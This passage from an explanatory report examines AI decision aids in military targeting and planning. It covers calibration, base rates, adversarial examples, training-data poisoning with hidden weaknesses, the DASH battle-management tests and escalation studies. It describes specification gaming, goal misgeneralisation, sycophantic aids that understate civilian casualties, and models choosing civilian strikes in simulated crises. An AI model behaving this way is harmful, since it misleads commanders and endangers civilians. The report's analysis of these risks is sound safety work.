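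*SPARC (2026)* cites a factory inspection program for finding defective parts that scored 99.1 per cent on one set of images and 71.0 per cent on another, in which the background, lighting and viewpoint differed from those in training. The score is the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen defective part as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The parts and defects also differed between the sets, which explains some of the drop. But in comparisons within a single set, performance still fell substantially when only the viewpoint changed.

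Maven seems to have had the same weakness. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated, it identified objects with roughly 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Developers have changed Maven's models since then, so its present accuracy may be quite different.

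Researchers often train and test a model on parts of the same collection of images, which can hide poor performance on other images. Pang and colleagues found that infrared detectors generalised poorly to other collections, and they warn that testing within one collection may exaggerate how well the detectors perform.

### When confidence doesn't match accuracy

A wrong label does less harm if the aid marks it as doubtful. Most classifiers attach a score to each answer, such as the 0.93 in the earlier example, and an officer will naturally read that score as a 93 per cent chance that the track is hostile. This reading is correct only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 93 of every 100 tracks with that score are hostile.

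The program in the Air Force test was badly calibrated. Simpson said its confidence was 90 per cent but it was right only about a quarter of the time, which he called "confidently wrong". An officer who believed the score would have expected one wrong answer in ten, when seven or eight were wrong.

The score can fail in this way because it measures only how strongly the input matches one label compared with the others. Suppose a model's hostile score rises with speed, and a track at 300 metres per second gets 0.90. The same formula might give 0.9999 to a track at 900 metres per second, even if no training example went that fast and the reading is a radar fault. Here the score rises as tracks become less like the training data, when an officer would want it to fall.

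In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) found an extreme case of misjudgement in image classifiers. They generated images that looked like random noise to a person, but a standard network assigned them to categories such as "cat" with more than 90 per cent confidence. A ship's radar is unlikely to produce such images by chance, so the result doesn't show how often such errors would occur at sea.

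### How rare are hostile tracks?

Even a calibrated score depends on how common hostile tracks are. Suppose an aid correctly classifies 99 per cent of hostile tracks and 99 per cent of harmless ones. On a quiet patrol, 1 track in 1,000 is hostile. The aid will almost certainly flag that one, but it will also flag about ten of the 999 harmless tracks, so only about one in eleven of its hostile calls is correct.

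In general, let h be the share of tracks that are hostile, d the share of hostile tracks that the aid flags, and f the share of harmless tracks that it flags. Then

P(hostile, given a hostile call) = (h × d) / (h × d + (1 − h) × f)

On the patrol this gives 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.00999), or 9 per cent. Now suppose the ship faces a raid of 100 hostile tracks, with 10 harmless ones among them. On average, the same aid flags 99 of the attackers and 0.1 of the harmless tracks as hostile, so nearly all its hostile calls are correct. But it labels about one attacker harmless, and a single missile could sink the ship.

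The aid is equally accurate on patrol and in the raid, but the officer should treat its output in nearly opposite ways. On patrol, most of its hostile calls are wrong and almost all of its harmless calls are right. In the raid, almost all of its hostile calls are right, but about one in eleven of its harmless calls misses an attacker.

Engineers can change the mix of errors by moving the alarm threshold, the score above which the aid labels a track hostile. The table compares three thresholds, using further assumed figures for the stricter one in the first row and the looser one in the last.

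| Threshold | Hostile tracks flagged | Harmless tracks flagged | Patrol: false alarms per 1,000 tracks | Patrol: hostile calls that are correct | Raid: attackers missed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90% | 0.1% | 1 | 47% | 10 |
| Middle | 99% | 1% | 10 | 9% | 1 |
| Loose | 99.9% | 10% | 100 | 1% | 0.1 |

The strict setting is tolerable on patrol but would let ten missiles through in the raid. With the loose setting, the aid would probably catch every attacker in the raid, but on patrol it would raise 100 false alarms for each real threat, and the crew would soon start ignoring its alarms.

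A short calculation shows how far apart the two best thresholds are. Let L be the strength of the evidence, meaning how many times likelier the track's behaviour would be if it were hostile than if it were harmless. The odds that the track is hostile are then L multiplied by the ratio of hostile to harmless tracks. Flagging a track is worthwhile if the expected cost of staying silent exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm, which happens when

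L > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (harmless tracks / hostile tracks)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the aid should flag a track on patrol only when L exceeds 999. In the raid, it should flag one when L exceeds 0.1, so even a track that looks five times more like a harmless aircraft than a hostile one should raise an alarm. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, both thresholds fall by a factor of 100, but the patrol threshold is still about 10,000 times the raid threshold.

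The ship could switch to a lower threshold when a raid begins, but someone or something must first recognise the raid, and the first missile of a surprise attack will arrive while the aid is still set for a patrol. The lower threshold is also dangerous, because the aid is likely to label a friendly fighter returning during the raid as hostile just when the crew is most ready to fire.

The mix of hostile and harmless tracks also changes what a score of 0.93 means. Suppose engineers trained the model on equal numbers of each, to make up for the shortage of hostile tracks, and that it is calibrated for that mixture. A score of 0.93 then corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1 that a track is hostile. On the patrol, where harmless tracks outnumber hostile ones by 999 to 1, the chance that a track with that score is hostile is about 1.3 per cent, while in the raid it is over 99 per cent.

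Lewis (2019), in *AI Safety*, notes that a built-in bias can be useful. Transcription software that treats all speech as English is more accurate where people speak English. An aid biased toward classifying tracks as harmless has a similar advantage on peacetime patrols but loses it when war breaks out. Berzins (2021), in *Weapon Systems Safety When Deploying AI Technology*, found the same problem in standard risk analysis, which treats the probability of an unwanted event as constant even though hostile action is much more likely in a conflict than in peacetime. His team found no method that accounted for this change.

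The raid calculation is optimistic because its estimate of one miss in 100 depends on the aid's errors being independent of one another. They might be if the attackers varied a good deal, but if all 100 are the same new type of missile, the aid may mislabel every one.

### The harmless swarms

Cruz and colleagues describe an American destroyer patrolling contested waters with a decision aid on board. The developers trained the aid on threats from many regions so that any command could use it. The aid has also recorded several drone swarms at sea, all of which approached the ship, apparently to watch it, and left without attacking. It now has a model of what a drone swarm looks like. Then a much smaller swarm approaches, and the aid doesn't recognise it as a threat or recommend a response. The drones attack the ship.

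This could happen without any fault in the software. Suppose the original training data included 20 swarms that attacked and 20 that didn't. A swarm with no distinguishing features would score about 0.5. The fleet then records 380 harmless swarms, and engineers add them to the data and retrain the model. Now 20 swarms in 420 are hostile, and the same swarm scores about 0.05, which accurately reflects how often swarms have attacked so far.

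An officer might notice that the last swarm was small and wonder what had changed. The small size may not affect the model's score, or may even lower it if the attacks in the original data involved large swarms.

This could happen by accident, if the opponent wanted only to watch the ship for several months and later decided to attack it. Or the opponent may have flown the harmless swarms on purpose, so that the aid would learn to ignore them. Cruz and colleagues consider both possibilities. The recordings would look the same in either case, and the harmless swarms would be correctly labeled, so no check on the accuracy of the data would reveal the deception.

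The deliberate version requires the opponent to know or guess that the aid learns from what it encounters. A model with fixed parameters wouldn't change until engineers retrained it. Cruz and colleagues recommend updating the aid's data on enemy tactics at least once a month. Without updates, the aid would gradually fall behind the opponent's real tactics, but frequent updates would add the harmless swarms to the training data sooner.

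People can be deceived this way too, since most officers would expect the next swarm to be harmless after 380 harmless ones. But an officer may have read that morning that the opponent was moving forces towards the coast, which the aid can't take into account unless engineers have made such reports one of its inputs. The deception could also spread further through software. If every ship in the fleet uses the same retrained model, swarms that approached a few ships will have lowered the score on all of them.

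In the opposite error, the aid labels a surveillance swarm hostile and the ship shoots it down. Cruz and colleagues suggest that this may not be a safety problem in itself, although it could provoke a deadly attack. That is reasonable for an opponent's drones, but if the aid makes the same mistake with a crewed aircraft, the shootdown itself kills people.

### Deception and tampering

An opponent can mislead an aid with camouflage and decoys, without knowing anything about machine learning. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes partly autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. This is one manufacturer's estimate, but he has little commercial reason to understate what the technology can do.

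An opponent could also tamper with the data. Lewis warns that someone with access to the training data could plant a hidden weakness in it without being noticed. The aid might then miss certain threats, or recommend a friendly unit or an airliner as a target. Such tampering is hard to detect because the aid can behave normally on every input that doesn't trigger the weakness, including those in an ordinary test. Once the aid is in service, false data in its live feeds can mislead it even if its training data were clean.

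Cruz and colleagues also consider a leak in which the opponent obtains the training data and learns what it does and doesn't cover. They rate this as unlikely but potentially critical.

Researchers have spent the most effort on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a model gives the wrong answer. The change is often too small for a person to notice. To measure resistance, researchers run a set of attack programs on test images and count the share that the model labels correctly both before and after every attack. They call this share robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues report that a standard image classifier had 94.78 per cent accuracy on unaltered images but 0 per cent robust accuracy against attacks that could change each colour value by at most about 3 per cent of its range.

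The paper's explanation is geometrical. Each small image consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. Real photographs of cats vary in only about 20 independent ways, so they form a thin sheet in that space. The images that the standard network confidently labels "cat" vary in about 3,060 independent ways, so they extend in nearly every direction. A picture of a truck therefore always has an image nearby that the network would call a cat. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller regions of images that they confidently gave the same label, as the explanation predicts. However, the paper reports that even the most robust network was still very far from human perception.

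In 2021 Berzins's team at the Naval Postgraduate School concluded that no published defence against adversarial examples was viable, although the team had developed one that it said outperformed earlier methods. Defences have improved since then. *Safety in Embodied AI (2026)*, a survey, describes models trained on altered images, software that checks or cleans inputs before the model receives them, and systems that combine several kinds of sensor data.

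The problem remains unsolved, however. *Position (2025)* describes a cycle in which researchers build a defence against particular attacks and others then find a way around it, and it concludes that such defences offer limited protection at best against a motivated attacker. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples (2026)* concludes that no defence yet combines provable guarantees, practical robustness and the ability to work on large models. Salvatore and colleagues judge that, after ten years of research, neural networks are still far easier to fool than human eyes. The 2021 finding therefore still broadly holds, at least for software that interprets images.

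It is less clear how much this matters to a warship. In these experiments the attack programs can edit the image file directly, whereas an opponent at sea usually has to change what a sensor picks up, from a distance and in changing weather. The results show that an aid can be fooled, but not how often an opponent would succeed. Combining radar with infrared makes the opponent's task harder, since a disguise that works on one may fail on the other. Combining them would not have helped the destroyer, because the aid would have called the last swarm harmless even if the sensors had reported it perfectly.

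## What goes wrong when AI proposes plans and courses of action?

Engineers can check whether an aircraft that a classifier labeled an airliner really was one, at least afterwards, but a plan has no known correct answer to check against. If a convoy takes the northern channel and loses two ships, nobody learns what would have happened if it had waited for the minesweepers. The northern plan may have been the better one and been unlucky. Even beforehand, choosing between the two plans means weighing speed against risk, and experienced officers can disagree about that without either of them making a mistake.

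Engineers therefore have to ask experts whether a plan looks workable, or run it through a simulation. Both methods are less reliable than checking the plan against a known correct answer, because experts can overlook the same things as the software and a simulation rests on its own assumptions.

Errors in plans also take longer to show than errors in identification. When the ship wrongly labels an aircraft hostile, the pilot may call in by radio within a minute. If the planners underestimate how much fuel the convoy will burn, they may not find out until the third day, when the tanker they could have sent along is two days behind. They could have fixed the error on the first day by changing one line of the plan.

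A well-written plan makes such errors harder to find. Suppose a draft states that both minesweepers will be ready on Tuesday, but one of them is in dock. The rest of the plan follows correctly from that statement, including the hours needed to clear the channel and the time the convoy sails. A reviewer who checks the times will find that they add up, and only someone who calls the dockyard will discover the problem. When tired people write a bad plan, they often leave gaps and contradictions that alert a reader, but a language model writes equally smooth prose whether or not it has the facts.

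### Twenty steps, each 98 per cent right

Suppose a plan rests on 20 steps, such as a refuelling, a handover between escorts and a tide calculation. Each is right 98 per cent of the time, and errors in one have nothing to do with errors in another. The chance that all of them are right is

0.98 × 0.98 × … (20 times) = 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

So one plan in three contains at least one error. For the whole plan to be right 95 per cent of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.7 per cent of the time.

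This isn't the chance that the operation fails, because some wrong steps hardly matter, good plans include spare time, and people improvise. The average plan in the example has only 0.4 wrong steps.

The weak part of the calculation is its assumption that errors are independent, because steps in a real plan share premises. Suppose ten of the 20 steps depend on one chart of the minefields and can fail only if the chart is wrong. If the chart is right 98 per cent of the time, the plan depends on 11 separate things instead of 20, and the chance that it is wholly right rises to about 80 per cent. But when the chart is wrong, all ten steps fail together, and a staff that could have fixed one of them at sea probably can't fix ten.

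Shared premises do the most damage to backup plans, because one error can defeat both the main plan and its backup. Suppose the main route and the alternative each have a 10 per cent chance of proving unusable. If the causes are separate, both fail 1 per cent of the time. If the same wrong chart accounts for 8 of those 10 percentage points on each route, both fail about 8 per cent of the time, and the backup adds very little protection. An opponent increases the risk by looking for the weakest step in the plan. An escort gap that lasts one hour in 96 would rarely matter if attacks came at random, but an opponent who knows about it will attack in that hour.

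### When an optimiser takes the objective literally

Some planning aids are optimisers, programs that search many possible plans for the one that scores highest on a formula. An optimiser doesn't make up facts, and engineers can read its formula. It goes wrong when the formula leaves out something the commander cares about.

An optimiser might plan a convoy of ten ships to maximise the average number expected to arrive. If all ten go north together tonight, there is a 92 per cent chance that they all get through and an 8 per cent chance that the opponent sinks every one, for an average of 9.2 ships. If they wait for the minesweepers, they will almost certainly lose exactly one ship, for an average of 9. The optimiser picks the first plan because its formula includes only the average. Many commanders would refuse to accept an 8 per cent chance of losing every crew to gain a fifth of a ship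 on average.

Engineers can add a limit on the worst loss if they think of it, but a risk they leave out has no effect on which plan the program chooses. The same program might strip a port of all its escorts because the formula covers only the convoy, or plan to arrive with empty tanks because nobody entered a fuel reserve.

A system that learns its objective from examples and rewards can learn one its developers did not intend. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes two ways this could happen. In specification gaming, the people training an aid reward something slightly different from what they want, and the aid might learn to favour low-value targets that are easy to confirm over valuable ones. In goal misgeneralisation, the objective is right but stops working when conditions differ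 from those in training (distribution shift), as when an aid rewarded for following existing doctrine meets an opponent who fights irregularly. These military examples are hypothetical, but according to the memo, researchers have seen the underlying failures in experiments with advanced models.

Searching through more plans also makes the winning plan look better than it is. Suppose several plans are equally good, and a simulation's estimates of their chances of success are typically off by about 5 percentage points in either direction. The plan with the highest score will usually be one whose chances were overestimated. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the winner's score will be about 4 points too high on average with three plans, and about 14 points too high with 300. An optimiser searching thousands of plans will therefore tend to select those that its simulation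 overrates most.

### When a language model writes the plan

A language model can fail in ways that an optimiser can't. It produces likely text, so if a planner asks for a ship's fuel consumption and the figure isn't in the material supplied, the most likely output is still a number of about the right size. Developers reduce this risk by giving the model verified data and instructing it to use nothing else.

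That does less to prevent omissions. Suppose the commander's guidance contains 40 restrictions. A plan that respects 39 of them reads just as well as one that respects them all. A reviewer can find an invented figure by looking up what is on the page, but to find a missing restriction, the reviewer has to check the plan against the whole list. If engineers enter the fortieth restriction into an optimiser as a hard limit, the program can't return a plan that breaks it. A language model offers no such guarantee, because the restriction is just more input text, which only makes some words in the output likelier than others.

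The plan may also change from one run to the next. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the program usually draws one at random. If "northern" has a probability of 55 per cent and "southern" 45 per cent, two runs can draw different words, and the rest of each plan follows from that word. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) repeatedly asked five models what to do in the same crisis and compared the meaning of the answers, not just the wording. All five were inconsistent, and some of the recommended courses of action had almost nothing in common. Turning off the random draw didn't solve the problem, because rewording the question without changing its meaning also changed the answers.

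Some variation helps a staff that wants to compare several plans. But a staff that runs the model only once cannot tell from the plan whether the model would produce it 99 times in 100 or 55 times in 100.

Finally, a language model may give the staff the answer they hope for, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy. Developers tune these models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often rate agreement highly. A planner who writes "confirm that the northern channel is feasible tonight" may get a confirmation, even though the same model would have listed mines as a hazard if asked what could make the channel impassable. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of an aid that understates expected civilian casualties when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. Sycophancy is a particular problem when a commander uses the aid for a second opinion, because the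 staff's preference has already shaped that opinion.

### What the Air Force's experiments found

Little public data exists on machine-made plans, and some of it comes from a series of US Air Force experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each experiment, software companies build tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an air campaign, and the Air Force compares results with and without the tools.

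According to ExecutiveGov (2025), battle managers in DASH 1 worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the prototypes. The Air Force claimed that planning was seven times faster with the prototypes and that mistakes did not increase. But the participants had already practised on the first scenario, so the software may not account for all of the improvement.

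DASH 2, in July 2025, was about choosing the best available weapon for a target someone else had identified. Six companies and one Air Force team took part. In DASH 3, that September, the tools had to produce whole courses of action. The tasks included planning an airstrike, redirecting aircraft whose home base had been damaged, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a Navy ship that was adrift. The table combines the service's own accounts with officers' remarks to reporters.

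| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 3 options in about 16 minutes | about 19 minutes |
| Software | 10 options in about 8 seconds | under 1 minute |
| Quality of human plans | no figure published | 48% "viable and tactically valid" |
| Quality of software plans | "on par" with humans; one tool about 70% valid | 97% for the best tool |

Henley's enthusiastic official account of DASH 2, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, was written for the public affairs office of the wing that ran the event. It reports that the software generated 30 times as many options as people did. Major General Robert Claude was more cautious in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He said that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that the errors were subtle, such as failing to allow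 for the right kind of sensor in particular weather. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* uses the word "hallucinations", which usually means invented facts, but Claude's example is an omission. The sensor exists and the plan reads sensibly, so only a reader who thinks about cloud cover would notice the problem.

Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 solutions per problem, and a battle manager who tried to read them all in that hour would have about 0.6 seconds for each. The tools ranked their solutions by how well they fitted the commander's intent. This ranking matters more than the number of options, because in practice nobody would read the options far down the list.

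Planning errors can cluster around a single fault, as they did in DASH 2. *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, published by DefenseScoop, cites Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, as saying that one fix to a company's algorithm would have raised its share of viable and valid recommendations from about 70 per cent to more than 90. At least two-thirds of that tool's errors therefore had the same cause. If errors were independent, all five top recommendations would be wrong with probability 0.3⁵, or about one in 400. But a problem that triggers a shared fault could spoil all five at once, and a battle manager who compared them would find that they agreed.

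### What "viable" meant

The most striking result in the series came from DASH 3, where the best software produced workable plans about twice as often as the people did. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports the percentages but doesn't define "viable and tactically valid", or say who judged the plans or how many there were. Ohlund said the tools took account of risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and the route, so a viable plan was presumably one that an expert thought could be carried out within those limits and that fitted the commander's intent. It wasn't necessarily the best plan, or one that would have worked against an opponent who reacted.

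Weather was also largely missing from the test. The simulation couldn't represent it fully, so the organisers announced its effects themselves, for example by declaring an airfield closed. Claude's example of a subtle error in DASH 2 was a sensor that didn't suit the weather, and DASH 3 gave the tools few chances to repeat that mistake.

Ohlund himself gave most of the reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems under stress, with one hour to solve them. Most participants knew air operations but not space or naval ones, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and under pressure the people forgot or misremembered what they had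 read. The software didn't have this problem, but the company behind the 97 per cent tool had prepared the material by hand, cleaning up every spreadsheet and translating the written guidance into a form the program could use. In a war, the guidance would change by the hour, and somebody would have to keep redoing this preparation.

The comparison also sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. A fairer test would compare the average tool with the average team, or choose the best tool on one set of problems and score it on another. Even so, some of the tools' advantage is probably real. People can forget a missile's range under pressure, and software that keeps the figure available should help.

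Ohlund also said that his team observed no hallucinations. The strength of this evidence depends on how many outputs they examined. If they had checked 100 and found none, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, since a tool with that rate would produce 100 outputs without a hallucination about one time in 20.

Producing courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing a plan that units can execute, so the 97 per cent covers only part of the work. The Air Force began to link steps in May 2026, when it connected tools from different companies so that one identified objects, another matched weapons to them and a third generated courses of action. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that his team could complete five or six taskings in the time that one used to take. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that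 the Air Force was still analysing the data, and gives no error rates. Error rates would be useful because the last tool would build a workable plan around an object that the first had misidentified.

### What models do in simulated crises

While DASH tested whether plans would work, other research examines whether language models choose actions that are too aggressive or unlawful. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models play the leaders of eight invented countries and scored how far each action escalated the crisis. All five models tested, which are now long out of date, tended to escalate in patterns that were hard to predict.

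*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted this design to study targeting. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1. In each run, one model played all six countries in an air conflict for 14 turns, and each country chose three actions per turn from a list of 30. The list ran from diplomatic messages to strikes on military bases. It also included strikes on five dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, and five purely civilian ones, such as hospitals and refugee camps. Each model played 30 runs, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. Only the region changed between scenarios.

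Drinkall counted the strikes on each kind of target. Attacking a civilian site breaks the law of war's principle of distinction, which allows attacks only on military targets. Strikes on dual-use targets can be lawful, but a commander has to weigh the military gain against the harm to civilians.

| Model | Runs with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
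| LLaMA 3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The first column shows that the models avoided civilian targets, though not reliably. Each run contained up to 252 choices (six countries, 14 turns, three actions), so models picking actions at random would have struck about 42 civilian sites per run and as many dual-use ones. Even LLaMA chose civilian targets only about a twelfth as often as chance would predict. The models avoided dual-use targets much less, choosing them roughly 40 per cent as often as chance would predict, and the differences between models on these targets were not statistically significant.

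The models also became more tolerant of harm as a crisis went on. Drinkall gave each dual-use or civilian target a casualty figure based on three historical attacks of the same kind, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. He warns that these figures are useful for comparing models but don't estimate real casualties. The rise would not show up in a test where each question is asked only once.

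Gemini and LLaMA both chose significantly more dual-use targets when the crisis was set in Eastern Europe than when an otherwise identical crisis was set in the South China Sea. Associations with the place names in the training text apparently influenced the choice of targets. Region had no detectable effect on civilian strikes.

There is little evidence on newer models. In a memo written after the Pentagon had used such aids in the war with Iran, Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research on simulated nuclear crises in which leading models showed a strong bias towards escalation under time pressure. They suggest that an aid may recommend a tactically sensible step without giving its political consequences enough weight. For the convoy, that could be a strike on radar stations on the opponent's mainland, which would make the passage safer but might also widen the war. The memo contains no experiments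 of its own, so it can't show whether the newest models escalate more or less than earlier ones.

### Do simulated crises predict what a staff would do?

There is a good case that the results of Drinkall's runs don't carry over to planning aids. The models acted as heads of government and no person reviewed their output, whereas a planning aid drafts options for officers and lawyers who can reject them. The menu offered "refugee camp" as a target, which no sensible planning tool would do. All six countries ran on the same model, so if that model tended toward aggression, the countries could have provoked one another. A military customer would also adapt the model before using it.

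Drinkall concedes much of this. He offers the results to illustrate possible risks and compare models, and doesn't claim to predict how adapted military systems will behave. But he argues that developers find it hard to remove associations a model has learned, so some of these tendencies could plausibly survive retraining. He also chose models from companies whose technology was already in American defence programmes.

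The objection is a good reason not to read the table as a forecast, because a reviewer would almost certainly stop a strike on a refugee camp. It is a weaker reason to ignore the differences between models. All three faced the same artificial conditions, and LLaMA still chose nearly four times as many civilian strikes as Gemini. The Pentagon's switch to other models inside Maven may therefore have changed that system's tolerance for harm without anyone deciding to change it.

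Human review is also least dependable for dual-use targets, which the models chose most often. A power station that supplies both a radar and a hospital may or may not be a lawful target, depending on how the expected civilian harm compares with the military advantage. If the aid understates that harm, both the proposal and the estimate look reasonable to the reviewer.

### The options nobody considers

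Planners who review an AI decision aid's list of proposed plans can only reject or amend what is on it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that decision aids structure the choice before any person takes part. This problem differs from automation bias because it can affect even planners who distrust the aid and check every line.

Suppose the aid gives the convoy's planners five courses of action, all through the northern channel, with different sailing times and escorts. The planners compare them carefully and pick the best. Nobody discusses flying in the most urgent cargo and sending the rest next week, because five plans already feel like a full set. The planners then request intelligence on the northern channel and reserve aircraft to cover it. By the next morning the northern plans are well supported and the alternatives have no preparation behind them, so an airlift proposed then will look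 worse than it would have the day before.

The wording of a request can also narrow the list of options. In an example from the same memo, an analyst learns that a target is about to move and asks the aid for new strike options using only the aircraft already in the area. The aid proposes a munition with a larger blast radius and raises its casualty estimate. The officers then weigh the risk that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians. They could also follow the target until an aircraft with a smaller weapon arrives, but the aid doesn't show that option because the analyst asked only for strikes with the aircraft already there.

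First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a battle manager in the DASH 3 experiment, said that some of the AI's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Such drafts are useful, but they are also a reason for worry because people who build on a draft usually keep its basic idea. However, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in DASH 2, found that the exercise led him to consider more options. He would automatically think of a reconnaissance aircraft when he needed to investigate something, but he now saw that a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk.

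Mucheberger added that he didn't have the training to make full use of other services' equipment. An aid expands a planner's options most when it suggests something the planner would never have thought of, but the planner is then less able to notice problems with the suggestion, for example that the proposed satellite can't see through the cloud.

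## Why do operators accept wrong advice and reject right advice?

Armed forces usually answer worries about a faulty aid by pointing to the person who reviews its output. That person can trust the aid too much or too little. Automation bias leads people to follow an aid's advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, despite evidence to the contrary. Under-reliance, which psychologists often call algorithm aversion, is ignoring or overruling correct advice. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a CSET brief, that automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users to make crucial and even obvious errors.

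### Bad flags and missing flags

An operator makes an error of commission by acting on bad advice. For example, an officer might fire on a returning friendly fighter because the aid labels it hostile, even though the pilot has called in by voice. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the aid raised no alarm. An officer who has stopped looking at the raw radar picture might miss a missile that appears there but that the aid hasn't flagged. Planners can make both errors, by copying a fuel figure the aid invented into a convoy plan or by missing an airspace closure that a summary left out.

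Omissions take far more work to catch than false alarms. On the quiet patrol, the aid with 99 per cent accuracy flags about 11 of every 1,000 tracks. The officer has to check only those 11 to find its false alarms, but has to check the other 989 to find a missed threat.

An operator can follow wrong advice without being biased. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) use "automation bias" to mean relying on an aid more than its reliability justifies. Suppose an aid is right 90 per cent of the time, an officer working alone is right 70 per cent of the time, and the officer can't tell the aid's good advice from its bad. The officer should then follow the aid every time, because that would produce ten errors per hundred decisions instead of thirty.

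Trust is calibrated when people rely on an aid about as much as its accuracy warrants. Calibration is difficult because that accuracy changes with conditions. If it drops sharply in fog, an officer who learned to trust the aid on clear days will trust it too much.

### When does human review help?

Suppose an aid is right 90 per cent of the time, and an operator who reviews its advice corrects half of its errors but wrongly overrules 5 per cent of its good advice. In 100 decisions, the operator accepts, on average, 85.5 of the 90 good recommendations and corrects 5 of the 10 bad ones. Together they are right 90.5 per cent of the time, half a percentage point better than the aid alone. If the operator instead overrules 10 per cent of the good advice, they accept only 81 good recommendations, and the combined accuracy falls to 86 per cent.

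To put this generally, let a be the share of the aid's advice that is right, c the share of its errors that the operator corrects, and w the share of its good advice that the operator wrongly overrules. Then

P(pair is right) = a × (1 − w) + (1 − a) × c

Review improves on the aid alone when this exceeds a, which happens when

c / w > a / (1 − a)

If an aid is right 90 per cent of the time, the operator must be nine times as likely to overrule a bad recommendation as a good one for even half of the overrides to be correct. A more accurate aid requires a higher ratio, which is harder to achieve.

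| Aid is right | c must exceed w by a factor of | Errors to catch, if w is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 7.5% |
| 80% | 4 | 20% |
| 90% | 9 | 45% |
| 95% | 19 | 95% |
| 99% | 99 | impossible |

If an aid is right 99 per cent of the time, an operator who caught every error but overruled 5 per cent of the good advice would make the pair less accurate than the aid alone. So if a navy improves its aid without changing the review procedure, operator reviews that used to raise accuracy can start to lower it.

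Accuracy gives every mistake equal weight, though, and a commander wouldn't. Suppose following a bad recommendation does ten times as much harm as rejecting a good one. Without review, the aid's 10 errors in 100 recommendations do 100 units of harm. If the operator catches half of those errors (c = 0.5) and overrules 10 per cent of the good advice (w = 0.1), the 5 bad recommendations that get through do 50 units of harm and the 9 good ones rejected add 9. Total harm falls from 100 to 59, even though accuracy drops from 90 per cent (a = 0.9) to 86. If following a bad recommendation does k times as much harm as rejecting a good one, review reduces total harm whenever c / w > a / (k × (1 − a)).

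The formula also helps identify which of the aid's calls to check, because a differs between hostile and harmless calls. On the quiet patrol, only about one hostile call in eleven is right. An officer who rejects half the false ones and a tenth of the true ones removes about five false alarms per 1,000 tracks and loses, on average, a tenth of a true warning. In the raid of 100 attackers, nearly all the hostile calls are right, so the same officer would reject about ten true warnings and prevent almost no false alarms, and should check the harmless calls instead.

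The value c is an average over different kinds of error, though the discussion above treats it as a single number. An operator may catch nearly every wrong label caused by a radar glitch and none caused by a silent transponder. If the opponent can choose which kind of error to provoke, the average is a poor guide to how many errors the operator will catch.

### Seven seconds to identify an aircraft

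Horowitz and Kahn showed pictures of aircraft to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten real ones, with 10 or 7 seconds per aircraft and part of the picture hidden.

After most answers, the participant received a recommendation and could change the answer or keep it. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the survey described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right. Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice.

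For their main finding, Horowitz and Kahn measured how much participants already knew about AI: whether they had heard about it, could answer two quiz questions about it, and had used it or written code. They then estimated how likely people at each level of knowledge were to switch their answers after advice from the algorithm.

| Measure of background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
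| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

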